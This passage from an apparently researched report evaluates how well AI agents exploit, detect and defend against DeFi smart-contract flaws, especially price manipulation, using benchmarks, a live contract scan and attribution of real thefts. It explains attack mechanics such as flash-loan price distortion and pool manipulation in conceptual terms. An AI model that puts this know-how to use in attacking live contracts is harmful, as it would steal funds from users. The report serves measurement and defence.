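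Cheng and colleagues also estimate that simulated revenue from Anthropic's models has doubled every 0.7 months (about three weeks) since Opus 4.5. When a few large contracts hold most of the money, one more successful exploit can raise the total sharply, so the doubling rate is weak evidence of how fast the models' skill is growing.

### Audit findings on an empty blockchain

SCONE-bench runs on forked chains, whereas EVMbench starts from an almost empty blockchain.

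Most of the flaws in EVMbench's tasks come from audit contests, so auditors thought them serious, but perhaps nobody ever exploited them. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes three tasks. In the detection task, the agent reviews a whole codebase and gets credit for each flaw it finds that human auditors also found. False alarms don't lower its score, because the graders can't reliably tell them from real flaws that the auditors missed. In the patching task, the agent has to remove a flaw without breaking the contract. In the exploitation task, it attacks contracts running on a local blockchain, and a program checks how much money it drained.

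OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 72% on EVMbench's exploitation task. The Decoder's headline, *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, overstates this result, because the task uses only 24 of the benchmark's 120 flaws. The score is equivalent to exploiting about 17 of those 24, with partial credit for taking some of the money. Scores rose quickly, since GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored 33%. Paradigm's *Introducing EVMbench* reports that the best models scored less than 20% when the project began.

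The score also seems to vary a lot from run to run. When Peng and colleagues repeated the exploitation task, GPT-5.3-Codex scored between 41% and 50%, depending on how much reasoning they allowed it, and more reasoning didn't reliably help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best score, 61%. Peng and colleagues ran most agents only once, and each of the 24 flaws is worth about four percentage points.

### Why an empty chain matters for price attacks

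Exploiting a missing permission check works the same way on an empty blockchain as on a busy one, but whether a price attack is profitable depends on how deep the liquidity pools are, what the attacker can borrow, and where the stolen tokens can be sold. None of this exists on an empty chain until the people who build the test add it.

In the earlier example, a pool held 1,000 ETH and $2,000,000, and an attacker had to spend $1,000,000 to raise the price from $2,000 to $4,500. If a test designer uses a pool with 10 ETH and $20,000 instead, the same price increase takes only $10,000, even though the lender's code and its weakness haven't changed. The designer could also make the attack impossible by giving the lender nothing to lend. These choices decide whether the attack is worth doing, which is the question that gave Park and Gleason's agent the most trouble.

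OpenAI acknowledges most of these limits. EVMbench sometimes uses mock contracts in place of the real services. It also leaves out attacks that depend on precise timing, so an attack that must hold a price up for several minutes would be hard to represent.

No one has published a count of how many EVMbench flaws concern prices or incentives, but Peng and colleagues examined two cases that give some idea. One codebase, from the lending project Abracadabra, had four serious flaws. Two involved price oracles, one was a rounding error, and one let somebody unbalance a pool during setup. Only 4 of 26 agent configurations found any of them. Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each found an oracle flaw, and no agent found the rounding error.

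The other case, Curves, sells tokens whose price rises by a formula as more people buy them. The exploitation task included three flaws in Curves, and no agent exploited more than one. The best attempt used a missing permission check to get a manager's powers, but no agent exploited the flaws that required manipulating how fees were shared out. An agent can therefore earn points on a project with a complicated economic design by exploiting an ordinary bug.

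However, agents sometimes find economic flaws and miss ordinary bugs. In Peng and colleagues' separate set of 22 real thefts, nearly every agent spotted a flaw in which selling a token altered the balances of its own trading pool, which Wu and colleagues would count as economic-state manipulation. Every agent missed a setup error, as well as a flaw that let an attacker use a flash loan to create too many tokens. The flaws that most agents found were confined to one function, while the ones they missed usually involved several contracts or an assumption about another service. Attacks on prices often have that structure, which may be why they seem harder for agents.

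### Objections to EVMbench

Two weeks after EVMbench came out, OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm that audits smart contracts, published two objections. The first was that most of the contract flaws in EVMbench came from public audit contests in 2024 and 2025. OpenZeppelin gave training cutoffs of May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2, so these models had probably seen many of the audit reports. EVMbench blocks web access during the test, but a model can still use what it learned in training.

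The second objection was that some of the flaws weren't real. OpenZeppelin's researchers checked only findings from after August 2025 and concluded that four of those rated high severity couldn't be exploited. In one, an attacker could supposedly collect two refunds by cancelling the same order twice. But the first cancellation erases the order's owner, and the contract doesn't allow an order with no owner to be cancelled. Another finding relied on a number wrapping around below zero, which the version of the programming language used there prevents automatically.

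The invalid findings probably affected detection scores more than exploitation scores, because in the exploitation task a program checks whether the attack took the money. In the detection task, an agent that ignored all four would have lost about three percentage points, enough to move it several places in a ranking where scores are close. All four are alleged coding errors, so the dispute has little direct bearing on how agents handle economic mechanisms.

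OpenAI and Paradigm do not appear to have replied publicly. OpenAI's page now lists 117 flaws instead of 120 and a top exploitation score of 71.0% instead of 72.2%. The change might be a response to OpenZeppelin, but it removes three flaws, not four, and is unexplained.

Peng and colleagues raised the same concern about training data, and their set of 22 thefts was meant to avoid it. The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'* (2026) quotes one of them, Yajin Zhou, saying that people and AI should work together because "neither can do the other's job". Zhou co-founded the security firm BlockSec, which, like OpenZeppelin, benefits commercially if human auditors are still needed. Paradigm, by contrast, has an interest in AI auditing succeeding, because it invests in crypto and has turned EVMbench's software into an auditing agent.

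The 110 failed attempts in Peng and colleagues' test are also hard to reconcile with the SCONE-bench results. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 13 of 20 post-cutoff thefts in SCONE-bench, but the newer Opus 4.6 succeeded on none of the 22 in Peng and colleagues' test. Both tests used real thefts and forked chains, but the SCONE-bench agents had eight attempts, a huge starting balance, and the contract's balances and trading information at the outset. Peng and colleagues gave their agents six hours per theft, but the agents had to look up the surrounding contracts and assemble the tokens they needed. The two tests also used different thefts. Still, a fall from 65% to zero with a newer model suggests that the set-up matters at least as much as the choice of model.

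### When the agent knows where the flaw is

Of the three benchmarks, only CyberChainBench has a published share for price manipulation, which accounts for 23% of its 541 cases, or about 125. In Huang and colleagues' detection task, the agent is told that the contract has a confirmed flaw and has to name the flaw's type and the faulty function. GPT-5.5 did best, getting both right in 37.5% of cases. It got the function right in 51% and the type right in 56%. An agent that always answered "accounting error", the most common type, would get the type right in 32%.

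The exploitation task covers 200 cases. The agent is given the type and function, and has 30 minutes to test its attack as often as it likes. Only its best attempt counts, and taking more than the real attacker did earns no extra credit. Huang and colleagues ran their main tests with the providers' safety filters off where they could, so refusals should rarely count as failures. GPT-5.5 again came first, recovering 43.7% of the attackers' profit on average, just ahead of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7.

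The average score includes both missing permission checks and manipulable prices. The hint probably helps more with a missing permission check, which leaves the agent little to work out, than with a manipulable price, where the agent still has to plan the attack.

Scores by difficulty partly show how agents handle longer attacks, because the easy cases take one step and the others usually take several.

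| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All exploitation cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.7% | 14.6% | 0.0% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 47.6% | 30.7% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.8% | 50.5% | 33.2% | 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.1% | 42.7% | 13.0% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.8% | 46.3% | 25.9% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.3% | 14.8% | 19.5% | 20.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40.3% | 36.9% | 25.8% | 36.6% |

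Every model's detection score falls steadily from easy to hard cases, with GPT-5.5 dropping from 43% to 35% to 28%. Exploitation scores don't follow this pattern, although Huang and colleagues write that every model does steadily worse as cases get harder. The OpenAI and Anthropic models, apart from GPT-5.2, did better at exploiting medium cases than easy ones. One reason may be that GPT-5.4 rated each case's difficulty from a working copy of the attack, mostly by how long the attack would take to write. An attack that is hard to think of could therefore be rated easy because it is quick to write.

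From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the score rose by 15 percentage points on easy cases, 36 on medium ones and 33 on hard ones. The newer models improved most on attacks with several steps, including many that use flash loans. This suggests that they have become better at something price manipulation requires, but it isn't proof, because attackers also use flash loans to increase the profit from ordinary bugs such as rounding errors.

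GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 recovered almost the same average share of the profit, but GPT-5.4 took $25.3 million in simulated money and GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million. As in SCONE-bench, a few large contracts can account for most of the total.

Huang and colleagues also asked agents to repair 94 of the contracts. A repair had to stop the original attack and still allow past legitimate transactions, and GPT-5.5 succeeded in 23.4% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 98.9% of the attacks, but only 1.1% of its repairs left normal use intact. Blocking all loans would likewise protect a lending contract from false prices, but it would also stop legitimate borrowing.

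### The drop on recent cases

Older attacks have more public write-ups, so Huang and colleagues compared 455 cases from before 2025 with 86 from 2025 onwards. Opus 4.7's detection score fell from 36.3% to 20.9%, and Gemini's from 39.1% to 26.7%. Exploitation scores fell less, by 2 to 6 percentage points. Opus 4.7's fell from 44.9% to 38.8%.

They suggest that a model's memory of an incident mostly supplies the type of flaw and its location. This would help in the detection task, but in the exploitation task every agent is given that information. The explanation is plausible, though recent flaws may also be harder to find because developers have learned to avoid the obvious ones.

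Some of the 86 recent cases could also be in the models' training data, in which case the drop on unfamiliar attacks may be larger than it looks. Huang and colleagues say that all 86 happened after the training cutoff of every model they tested, but those models include Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, whose training data run well into 2025 by OpenZeppelin's dates.

The small drop in exploitation is also based on few cases. If the 200 exploitation cases have the same mix of dates as the full benchmark, only about 32 of them are recent. With so few, a difference of six percentage points could easily be due to chance.

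### What a pooled score can reveal about mechanisms

A little arithmetic shows how much a pooled score leaves open. Let *w* be the share of cases that are price manipulation, *m* the agent's score on those cases and *b* its score on all the others. The pooled score *S* is then:

*S* = *w* × *m* + (1 − *w*) × *b*

GPT-5.5's overall score (*S*) on CyberChainBench's exploitation task is 43.7%. If the 200 cases have the same mix of flaws as the full benchmark, price manipulation makes up 23% of them (*w*). The overall score would then fit a success rate of zero on price manipulation and 57% on everything else, or 100% on price manipulation and 27% on everything else, though neither extreme is likely. SCONE-bench probably has a similar mix because it draws on the same collection, in which case its 207 successes out of 405 are just as uninformative about price manipulation.

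If price manipulation is at least as hard as the other flaws, GPT-5.5's score on it is at most 43.7% and could still be zero. That assumption isn't safe, because the strongest models did better on the medium cases than on the easy ones.

With *w* at 23%, a pooled score has to exceed 77% before it guarantees any success on price manipulation. Mythos Preview's 12 out of 12 is above that threshold, so it succeeded on every type of flaw in the test. But with only 12 cases, a model with an underlying success rate of 74%, just below the threshold, would still have about a 1 in 40 chance of getting them all right. The result proves that Mythos Preview could exploit Makina, but it doesn't establish how often the model would succeed on similar attacks.

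For governance takeovers, *w* is zero or near zero in all three benchmarks, so even a perfect score would be almost no evidence that an agent can win a vote.

The gap for price manipulation would be easy to close because Huang and colleagues have already labelled every case by type. Their exploitation task probably includes about 46 price manipulation cases, more than twice as many as Park and Gleason tested. If an agent scored around 44% on these, the margin of error would be wide, at roughly 14 percentage points either way, but it would still rule out both extremes that the pooled score allows.

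## Have agents found such attacks before anyone else?

AI agents have found exploitable flaws in smart contracts that nobody was known to have noticed before, but the well-documented ones are software bugs. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of an agent being the first to find an exploit in an economic mechanism, in a test or a real theft, though it may have happened without anyone reporting it.

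Reproducing a past attack is easier than finding a new one, even if the agent has never read about the past attack. Claude Mythos Preview had to work out how to exploit Makina, but the researchers chose that contract because a thief had already robbed it. In a benchmark of past thefts, every contract is exploitable, so the agent always has a reason to keep looking. Someone searching live contracts has to pay to examine many sound ones, and when the agent finds nothing, they can't tell whether it missed a flaw or there was none.

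### A scan of 2,849 new contracts

The clearest evidence of discovery comes from a scan that Xiao and colleagues ran on October 3, 2025. They started with the 9.4 million contracts created over the previous six months on Binance Smart Chain, a blockchain similar to Ethereum. They kept only tokens that had traded in September, had published source code and had at least $1,000 available on decentralized exchanges. That left 2,849 contracts, none with a known flaw. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each examined every contract once, in simulation.

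Both agents found the same two flaws, worth $3,694 in simulated revenue. Running GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, so the profit was $218 before labor costs.

One of the flaws was the fee-sharing bug described earlier. The other was in a token that gives its holders a share of every transaction. The developers had added a calculator so that holders could estimate their rewards, but forgot to mark it as read-only. So each use credited the user with extra tokens, which an agent could collect and sell for about $2,500.

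Both flaws are in the code, not the incentives, because each attack fails once the programmer adds what was left out. Exploiting the calculator flaw did take a little understanding of markets, since every sale lowers the token's price and selling more tokens eventually stops adding to the profit.

The scan is weak evidence of whether the agents could have found a mechanism-level exploit. It covered only contracts that were themselves tradable tokens, which would leave out most lenders that rely on a pool's price. It could have found tokens whose code upsets the balances of their own trading pools, a pattern behind about a quarter of the attacks that Wu and colleagues collected. The agents found none, but nobody knows how many existed. Both models are more than a year old, and current ones might do better.

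The agents weren't far ahead of other people. While Xiao and colleagues were arranging to rescue the money at risk from the calculator flaw, an anonymous person recovered it and returned it to its owners. A thief used the fee-sharing flaw to take about $1,000 four days after the agents found it.

The profit also depends heavily on timing. In June 2025, when the token's markets held more money, the calculator flaw alone could have yielded nearly $19,000. A scan then might have earned almost six times what it cost, even with the same agents.

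### A1's past attacks

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) describes an earlier system called A1, which gives a language model tools to read a contract, write an attack and test it on a forked chain. The paper presents A1 as a way to discover vulnerabilities, but all 36 test cases were real thefts from April 2021 to April 2025, so the results show it reproducing known attacks rather than finding new ones. The results are also dated, since the tests were run in the summer of 2025 with models such as OpenAI's o3-pro.

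Six models each had two runs at every case, with up to five attempts per run. At least one run succeeded in 26 of the 36 cases. The headline success rate of 63% covers only the 27 cases taken from an existing test set, VERITE, of which the models solved 17. ItyFuzz, a conventional tool that automatically tries large numbers of inputs, solved 10 of the same 27.

Unlike the larger benchmarks, A1 has published exploitation results for each type of flaw:

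| Main flaw | Cases | Solved in any run | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token rules and pool accounting | 13 | 6 | 12% |
| Access control | 9 | 7 | 40% |
| General logic | 7 | 6 | 44% |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 3 | 19% |
| Oracle or pricing | 2 | 2 | 38% |
| Predictable randomness | 1 | 1 | 8% |
| Signature checks | 1 | 1 | 67% |

Neither of the two cases that suggest A1 did well on prices is a clear example of price manipulation. In one, a contract issued uniBTC, a token meant to track bitcoin, in exchange for ETH at a rate of one for one. A bitcoin was worth far more than an ETH, so an attacker could exploit the contract without distorting any price.

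Gervais and Zhou list the other case, "bunn", as oracle manipulation. Four of its 12 runs counted as successes, with a recorded profit of zero. The label is doubtful. They match the case to an entry for PancakeBunny, an investment service that lost tens of millions of dollars in May 2021, but date it to June 2023 and put the real loss at about $13,000. They probably matched it to the wrong incident. If so, A1 may not have reproduced any oracle manipulation.

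The 13 pool-accounting cases are more informative. Many of them resemble what Wu and colleagues call damage to a pool's state. A1 solved 6 of the 13, compared with 20 of the other 23 cases. In several of the failures, the agent was working with the right pool but never found the order of steps or the amounts that would have made money. Park and Gleason later saw similar failures with a newer model. However, some of these attacks would count as bugs under a strict test.

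A1's simulated revenue of $9.33 million is weak evidence of reasoning, because 92% of it came from one case, Uranium Finance, the exchange in the Manhattan trial. To check for memorization, Gervais and Zhou removed all the functions from eight contracts and asked six models to name the flaws. Three models confidently identified Uranium's flaw even though the faulty code was gone.

Their analysis of the economics has aged better. They imagine an attacker and a defender who scan new contracts with the same tool, at $3 a contract, and who each get there first half the time. If one contract in 1,000 is exploitable, the attacker breaks even when the average flaw is worth *V* dollars, where:

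0.001 × *V* ÷ 2 = 3

That gives *V* = $6,000. A defender who reports the flaw for a typical reward of 10% of its value needs flaws worth $60,000 on average, so there are many flaws that only a thief would find worth looking for.

The same formula applies to Xiao and colleagues' scan. About one contract in 1,400 had a flaw that GPT-5 could exploit, so at $1.22 a contract, each flaw cost $1,738 to find. The flaws were worth $1,847 on average, just enough for a searcher with no competition to make a profit. A searcher who lost half the races to an equal rival would have lost money, because breaking even would have required flaws worth twice the cost, or $3,476. Nobody appears to have measured how often new contracts have mechanism-level weaknesses, so the same calculation can't yet be done for those weaknesses.

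### Thefts that people blame on AI

Several companies have linked AI to the rise in real thefts. Most of them sell protection against such thefts or investigations of them. They may be right, and they probably see more attacks than anyone else, but their financial interest is a reason to ask what their evidence is.

In June 2026 Mitchell Amador, the chief executive of Immunefi, blamed new AI models for a rise in DeFi thefts. Immunefi's research shows a record number of attacks in the first half of the year, but the rise is much less obvious in the public collection that Kou and Shen counted. In 2026 the collection's total incidents and its cases of price and oracle manipulation were both running somewhat above the pace of 2025 but below that of 2023. The collection misses many incidents, so it isn't enough to refute Amador, but it gives little support to the idea that AI has set off a wave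 of economic attacks.

The Block's *Immunefi says DeFi is 'getting safer' as exploit losses fall 74%* reports a more reassuring view from Immunefi, that better oracles and access controls have reduced losses since 2022. The company's two positions can both be true, because that comparison ends in 2025. But neither the earlier fall in losses nor a rise in attacks after a new model comes out shows whether attackers used AI.

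The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis makes the narrower claim that attackers stole at least $36.7 million over six months from contracts with unpublished source code, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors*. AI may have helped, because an attacker without the source has to interpret compiled code, which is slow for a person and much quicker with a good model.

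But attackers were stealing from contracts like these before capable agents existed, and CyberChainBench includes at least 30 such thefts from before 2025. To establish that AI made a difference, Chainalysis would need to show that the share has risen and that AI caused the increase.

The thefts that Chainalysis lists also came from bugs. The largest, from Truebit, was worth about $26 million, or 70% of the total. In the other three, the contracts failed to check a caller's permission, an input, or the identity of a contract calling back.

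Truebit's contract mispriced its token only because of an integer overflow, which is a software bug. DL News' *Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars* calls the cause a "pricing-logic flaw", which makes the theft sound like an exploit of the economic mechanism. Gabi Urrutia of the security firm Halborn thought AI had likely assisted the theft, because the code was more than five years old and AI makes old code easier to search. He had no direct evidence, and DL News says nobody has confirmed it.

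Later tests make it less likely that an agent found the Truebit flaw by itself. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, only Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview could exploit the contract, and neither had been publicly released by the time of the theft in January 2026. The Anthropic models then available to the public don't seem to have been able to do this unaided, but the thief could have used another company's model or been a skilled person who used AI for part of the work.

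Stephen Ajayi of Hacken, another security firm, says his company sees identical attack attempts on many contracts at once, and thousands of contracts probed within minutes. He considers this consistent with AI, but also with "scripted" searching. Ordinary programs have been able to repeat one attack against thousands of addresses for as long as DeFi has existed.

Gizmodo's *Crypto Security Pioneer* reports that Manuel Aráoz, a co-founder of OpenZeppelin, now considers all of DeFi unsafe because of coding agents and has advised friends and family to withdraw their money. His warning about what AI could do may be right, but it isn't evidence that AI was behind any particular theft.

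Defenders have also made a documented discovery, though it too was a software bug. DL News reports that Octane Security used its AI tool to find a serious flaw in Nethermind's software, which helps run the Ethereum blockchain.

### The April 2026 thefts

The most important candidates are the thefts from Drift and KelpDAO in April 2026, because they were large and one involved manipulating a market. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) puts KelpDAO's loss at $292 million, slightly more than Drift's.

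The claim that AI helped comes from Nick Carlsen, an investigator at TRM Labs who specializes in North Korean crypto crime. According to Bloomberg, he thought it highly likely because the thefts were much more sophisticated than earlier ones. The Next Web (2026) repeated the claim, citing Bloomberg, and the Miami Herald carried almost the same text as Bloomberg, so all three outlets were reporting the judgement of one investigator.

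The OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Cause Major Losses in Crypto Industry* (2026), an entry in an automated monitor of AI incidents, made the connection even earlier. It is dated four days after the Drift theft, and its AI-written summary gives Drift as an example of losses caused by AI-powered hacking. The stated reason for including the entry is that a news article linked AI tools to cheaper hacking and large losses. The OECD warns that such entries don't represent its official views, but anyone who counts AI incidents from the database could easily treat Drift as an established case.

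KelpDAO lost its money through a bridge, a service that moves assets between blockchains. The bridge relied on a single verifier to confirm transfers, a design weakness that has little to do with prices or votes.

Drift is closer to a mechanism-level exploit. Islam reports in *North Korea's Crypto Hack Surge Put Drift and Kelp DAO in Focus* that the attackers traded a token with themselves to make it look real, much as Eisenberg did with Mango's token. But they had also spent months deceiving the people who approve Drift's transactions, and TRM Labs describes three weeks of preparation on the blockchain before a theft that took about 12 minutes. AI could have helped choose the target, write messages to the victims or design the fake market, but a state-backed group with that much time could also have planned such a sophisticated theft without it.

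Published accounts disagree on who was responsible for the two thefts, and the tools they used are even harder to identify. TRM Labs describes two distinct North Korean groups, whereas Islam connects both thefts to one group, known as TraderTraitor.

### Why attribution is hard

There are reports of AI-run attacks on ordinary software. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, covers one from November, in which Google described criminals and state-backed groups using teams of AI agents to exploit software flaws. Coverage of DeFi thefts between September and early December 2026 doesn't seem to include a similar case in which AI agents manipulated a price or captured a vote.

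A blockchain records what an attacker did, but not how the attacker came up with it. A person and an agent planning the same oracle manipulation can produce identical transactions. Even clear signs of automation wouldn't prove that an agent found the attack, because the attacker may have used a conventional tool such as FlashSyn.

That leaves investigators with indirect signs such as speed, scale and sophistication. A sign is stronger evidence of AI if it rarely appears without AI. An investigator who starts with even odds that AI designed an attack, and wants to be 95% sure, needs evidence 19 times as likely to appear if AI designed the attack as if people did. Thousands of identical attempts fall far short of that, because an ordinary script produces them too. Sophistication might be better evidence, but nobody seems to have measured how often well-funded groups design equally sophisticated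 attacks without AI.

The question whether an attacker "used AI" may also be too vague. The security firm zkSecurity argues that AI can change the economics of hacking just by making each stage cheaper, such as learning how an unfamiliar service works, suggesting weaknesses or writing a trial attack, even if it doesn't find and exploit a flaw by itself. On that view, most attackers probably use AI for something by now, just as most programmers do. It would be much more significant if an agent had noticed a manipulable price that the attacker would otherwise have missed, but usually only the attacker knows whether that happened.

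The public record is probably incomplete for defenders as well. A lender that learns its price source is easy to distort can often fix the problem by changing a setting, and has little reason to tell anyone. An agent working for an auditor or a DeFi service may therefore have been the first to find such a weakness, with no public record of it. The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that agents can't find these weaknesses first.

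Logs of what the agent did would be the best evidence. Ajayi wants better records of agents' actions for this reason, and a company that runs a model for its customers may be able to check what they asked it to do. But thieves can avoid such checks by running a freely available model on their own computers. A security team could provide convincing evidence more easily than someone investigating a theft. After a service has fixed a pricing or voting weakness, the team could publish a dated transcript of its agent finding it first.

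## Can AI tools recognize these attacks in time to stop them?

The best AI tools recognize most known price manipulation attacks from the transaction record, but their warnings usually come too late to stop a theft that takes a single transaction. Tools that look for the weakness in a service's code could warn earlier, but the best one in a recent comparison found just under half of the attacks.

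Before launch, a developer can still change anything but has only the code to examine. Once a service is running, a monitor can examine real trades and price movements, which are much better evidence. However, it has very little time to act, because all the steps of an atomic transaction take effect together. A monitor that reads completed transactions can't prevent the first theft, but it can help the operators pause the service before a second one.

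To prevent the first theft, a monitor has to examine transactions while they wait to enter the blockchain. Wu and colleagues point out that attackers can avoid this by sending transactions through private channels.

### Working out which way a price moved

Older monitors calculate the exchange rate between two tokens and raise an alarm if it moves abnormally. This works if the price comes from a standard formula such as the constant-product rule, but many services use their own. *DeFiScope* (Zhong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.2% of 95 price manipulation attacks involved custom formulas.

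One of these attacks took $19 million from the lender UwULend in June 2024. UwULend priced a token by taking the median of several prices, some current and some averaged over time. The attacker distorted the current prices, which moved the median by only about 4%. The monitor DeFort missed the attack because it compares each price with its usual range, and a 4% change was within that range. A stricter limit would have caught it, but would also have flagged many ordinary price movements.

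DeFiScope infers whether a price rose or fell rather than calculating the exchange rate. It uses the token transfers in a transaction to work out what the user did, such as trading, depositing or borrowing. It then gives a language model the code that sets the price and the changes in the relevant balances. The model identifies the pricing formula and scores, from 1 to 10, how credible it is that the price went up or down. In the earlier example of a large ETH purchase, the model would only need to detect that ETH became more expensive. Ordinary software then compares the user's actions and the price movements with eight known attack patterns.

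Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, extra training on fewer than 100 examples from one constant-product pool. The training cost $8 and raised the number of attacks the model detected from 58 to 76 of the 95. Among the attacks on custom formulas that reached the model, the detection rate rose from 60% to 93%, even though none of the training examples used a custom formula.

The researchers also ran DeFiScope on 968 suspicious transactions that a security company had selected, mainly for their large profits. It flagged 153 as price manipulation, and they confirmed 147 of these (96%), including 81 attacks that had not been reported before. That percentage doesn't measure how many attacks the tool missed. The 95 known attacks are a better guide to that, and DeFiScope missed 20% of them.

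### DeFiFusion and the problem of rare attacks

*DeFiFusion* (Cao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier on past attacks instead of writing patterns by hand. The classifier receives numerical descriptions of each event in a transaction and of the source code involved. A language model produces the code description but isn't asked to reason about prices. The code matters because the same large trade could be harmless arbitrage or part of an attack, depending on whether another contract relies on the pool's latest price.

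In tests published in September 2026, DeFiFusion caught 222 of 225 attacks, with a precision of 96.1%. Cao and colleagues also trained a version only on attacks up to 2024 and tuned it on attacks from 2025. That version caught all 18 attacks in their data from the first half of 2026. One of the 18 exploited an integer overflow in Truebit, so the attacks that the tool classifies as price manipulation include some that exploit software bugs.

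DeFiScope caught only 120 of the same 225 attacks. It couldn't run on 47 of them because its input was incomplete, and Cao and colleagues used a different language model for the attacks that weren't in the original study. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to DeFiScope, but its 80% detection rate on the original 95 attacks probably overstates how well it would do on other attacks.

DeFiFusion's precision would also be lower in real use. About one in six transactions in its main test was an attack, and the rest were 1,150 harmless ones. Let *b* be the share of transactions that are attacks, *r* the share of attacks that the tool catches and *f* the share of harmless transactions that it flags. Then:

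precision = *r* × *b* ÷ (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Over ten runs, DeFiFusion raised nine false alarms, which puts the false-alarm rate *f* at about 0.08%. If one transaction in 10,000 were an attack, precision would fall to about 11%, with eight false alarms for every real attack, and a service that paused at every alarm would soon lose its users.

The false-alarm rate could be higher still, because the harmless transactions in the test may have been too easy to tell apart from attacks. The typical harmless transaction contained no trades between tokens, while trades made up 17% of the events in a typical attack. All the false alarms came from nine nearly identical harmless transactions that did contain many trades. DeFiFusion may therefore be partly detecting heavy trading, and if so, it could often flag arbitrage, the main use of flash loans.

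The evidence on false alarms is better for DeFiScope. It raised none on 96,800 harmless transactions, so its false-alarm rate on similar transactions is probably below about 3 in 100,000.

### Fast tools, late warnings

DeFiScope takes 2.5 seconds on average to analyze a transaction. DeFiFusion takes less than 25 milliseconds if it has processed the contract's code in advance, but it needs a complete record of the transaction's events, which doesn't exist until the transaction has run on the blockchain or in a simulation. Cao and colleagues describe their method as both "post-hoc forensic analysis" and a "real-time guardrail". They suggest that operators could pause a service while the network is still confirming the transaction, but this would normally be too late to stop a theft that has already run in a single transaction.

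Attacks that take several transactions leave more time to respond, but DeFiScope examines each transaction separately. Eight of the 19 attacks it missed were spread over more than one transaction, including one that took 48 hours. It is therefore less reliable on the attacks that operators would have the best chance of stopping. Tools that check DAO proposals have a better chance of catching an attack in time, because members can usually read a proposal for days before it takes effect.

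### What seven detectors missed

In November 2026, Wu and colleagues compared seven detectors. They ran five of them on the 276 attacks behind their taxonomy of economic-state manipulation. They couldn't obtain everything needed to run the other two, DeFort and DeFiScope, so they used published results on the smaller set of 95 attacks. To measure false alarms, they used 441 well-regarded DeFi applications.

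| Detector | What it examines | Language model | Attacks found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartCat | Mainly the attacker's contract | None | 139 of 276 | Not tested |
| GPTScan | Source code | GPT-4o | 134 of 276 | 54 |
| DeFiTainter | Compiled code | None | 96 of 276 | 7 |
| PMDetector | Source code | GPT-4.1 | 87 of 276 | 13 |
| DeFiRanger | Transactions | None | 69 of 276 | 0 |
| DeFiScope | Transactions | GPT-3.5 with extra training | 76 of 95 | 0 |
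| DeFort | Transactions | None | 50 of 95 | 0 |

SmartCat, which doesn't use a language model, found the most attacks (50.4%). It mainly examines contracts that attackers have written, so it could give a warning if an attacker puts the contract on the blockchain some time before using it. But developers can't use it to check whether a new service is safe, because there is no attacker's contract to examine yet.

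GPTScan did almost as well using the victim's source code, which a developer has before launch. It found 56% of the attacks for which source code was available (36 had none) and raised false alarms on about 13% of the sound applications it could analyse. PMDetector, the other source-code tool that uses a language model, raised far fewer false alarms but found only 36% of the attacks it could analyse.

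Wu and colleagues blame many of the misses on fixed patterns. GPTScan uses function names and keywords to choose which parts of the code to send to its language model. In one case, a token sale took its price directly from an exchange that an attacker could manipulate. GPTScan extracted 13 functions from the contract, but none matched its price manipulation rule, so the faulty one never reached the model. PMDetector missed the LUME flaw for a similar reason. These scores therefore reflect the filters as much as the models' ability to reason about prices.

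The detectors also do poorly on flaws that depend on what a balance or price means economically. One attacker raised the recorded value of some collateral by sending money directly to a contract connected to the lender MetaLend, without making any suspicious trade. SmartCat and DeFiTainter both missed the attack because SmartCat checks for trading patterns and DeFiTainter for particular kinds of transfer. GPTScan found 12 of 13 flaws in which a contract used a figure before updating it, which is visible in the order of the code. It found only one of seven flaws in which a contract misvalued a bundle of assets, because detecting those requires working out what the bundle is worth.

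Many false alarms occurred because the tools didn't check whether an attacker could use the weakness. GPTScan overlooked permission checks in 16 of its 54 false alarms. In seven of its 13 false alarms, PMDetector assumed without good reason that an attacker could influence something outside the contract, such as a price feed.

Wu and colleagues suggest using language models earlier, to work out which economic conditions a service depends on. Conventional software could then trace how the code uses them, and a simulation could test whether an attack works. Agents that write attacks and run them on a forked chain already do the last step. A developer who acts only on working attacks would have few false alarms, but would miss any weakness that the agent couldn't exploit.

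### Proving a limit on what an attacker can take

A mathematical proof can rule out attacks that nobody has thought of. *A formal framework for the economic security of DeFi compositions* (Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino, 2026) sets out a way to prove, without relying on AI, that connecting a new service to existing ones doesn't increase what an attacker can take from it.

Let *L*(all) be the most an attacker can make the new service lose when free to use every contract on the blockchain. Let *L*(new) be the most the attacker can make it lose by calling only the new service. The connection is safe, in their sense, if:

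*L*(all) = *L*(new)

Suppose a contract holds 10 ETH and pays it out if a token's price passes a certain level. If the contract reads the price from a pool, an attacker with enough money can move that price and collect the 10 ETH. An attacker who can't interact with the pool gets nothing, so *L*(all) is 10 ETH, *L*(new) is zero and the connection is unsafe. If the contract instead uses a price that only a trusted owner can set, the two losses are equal.

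Bartoletti and colleagues prove results for attackers with limited money and with unlimited money, the second of which covers flash loans. When the attacker has unlimited money, it is enough to show that nothing they do elsewhere can change what the new service reads. A lending service fails this test if it takes its prices from a pool the attacker can distort, and passes if the attacker can influence neither its price source nor its interest-rate calculation.

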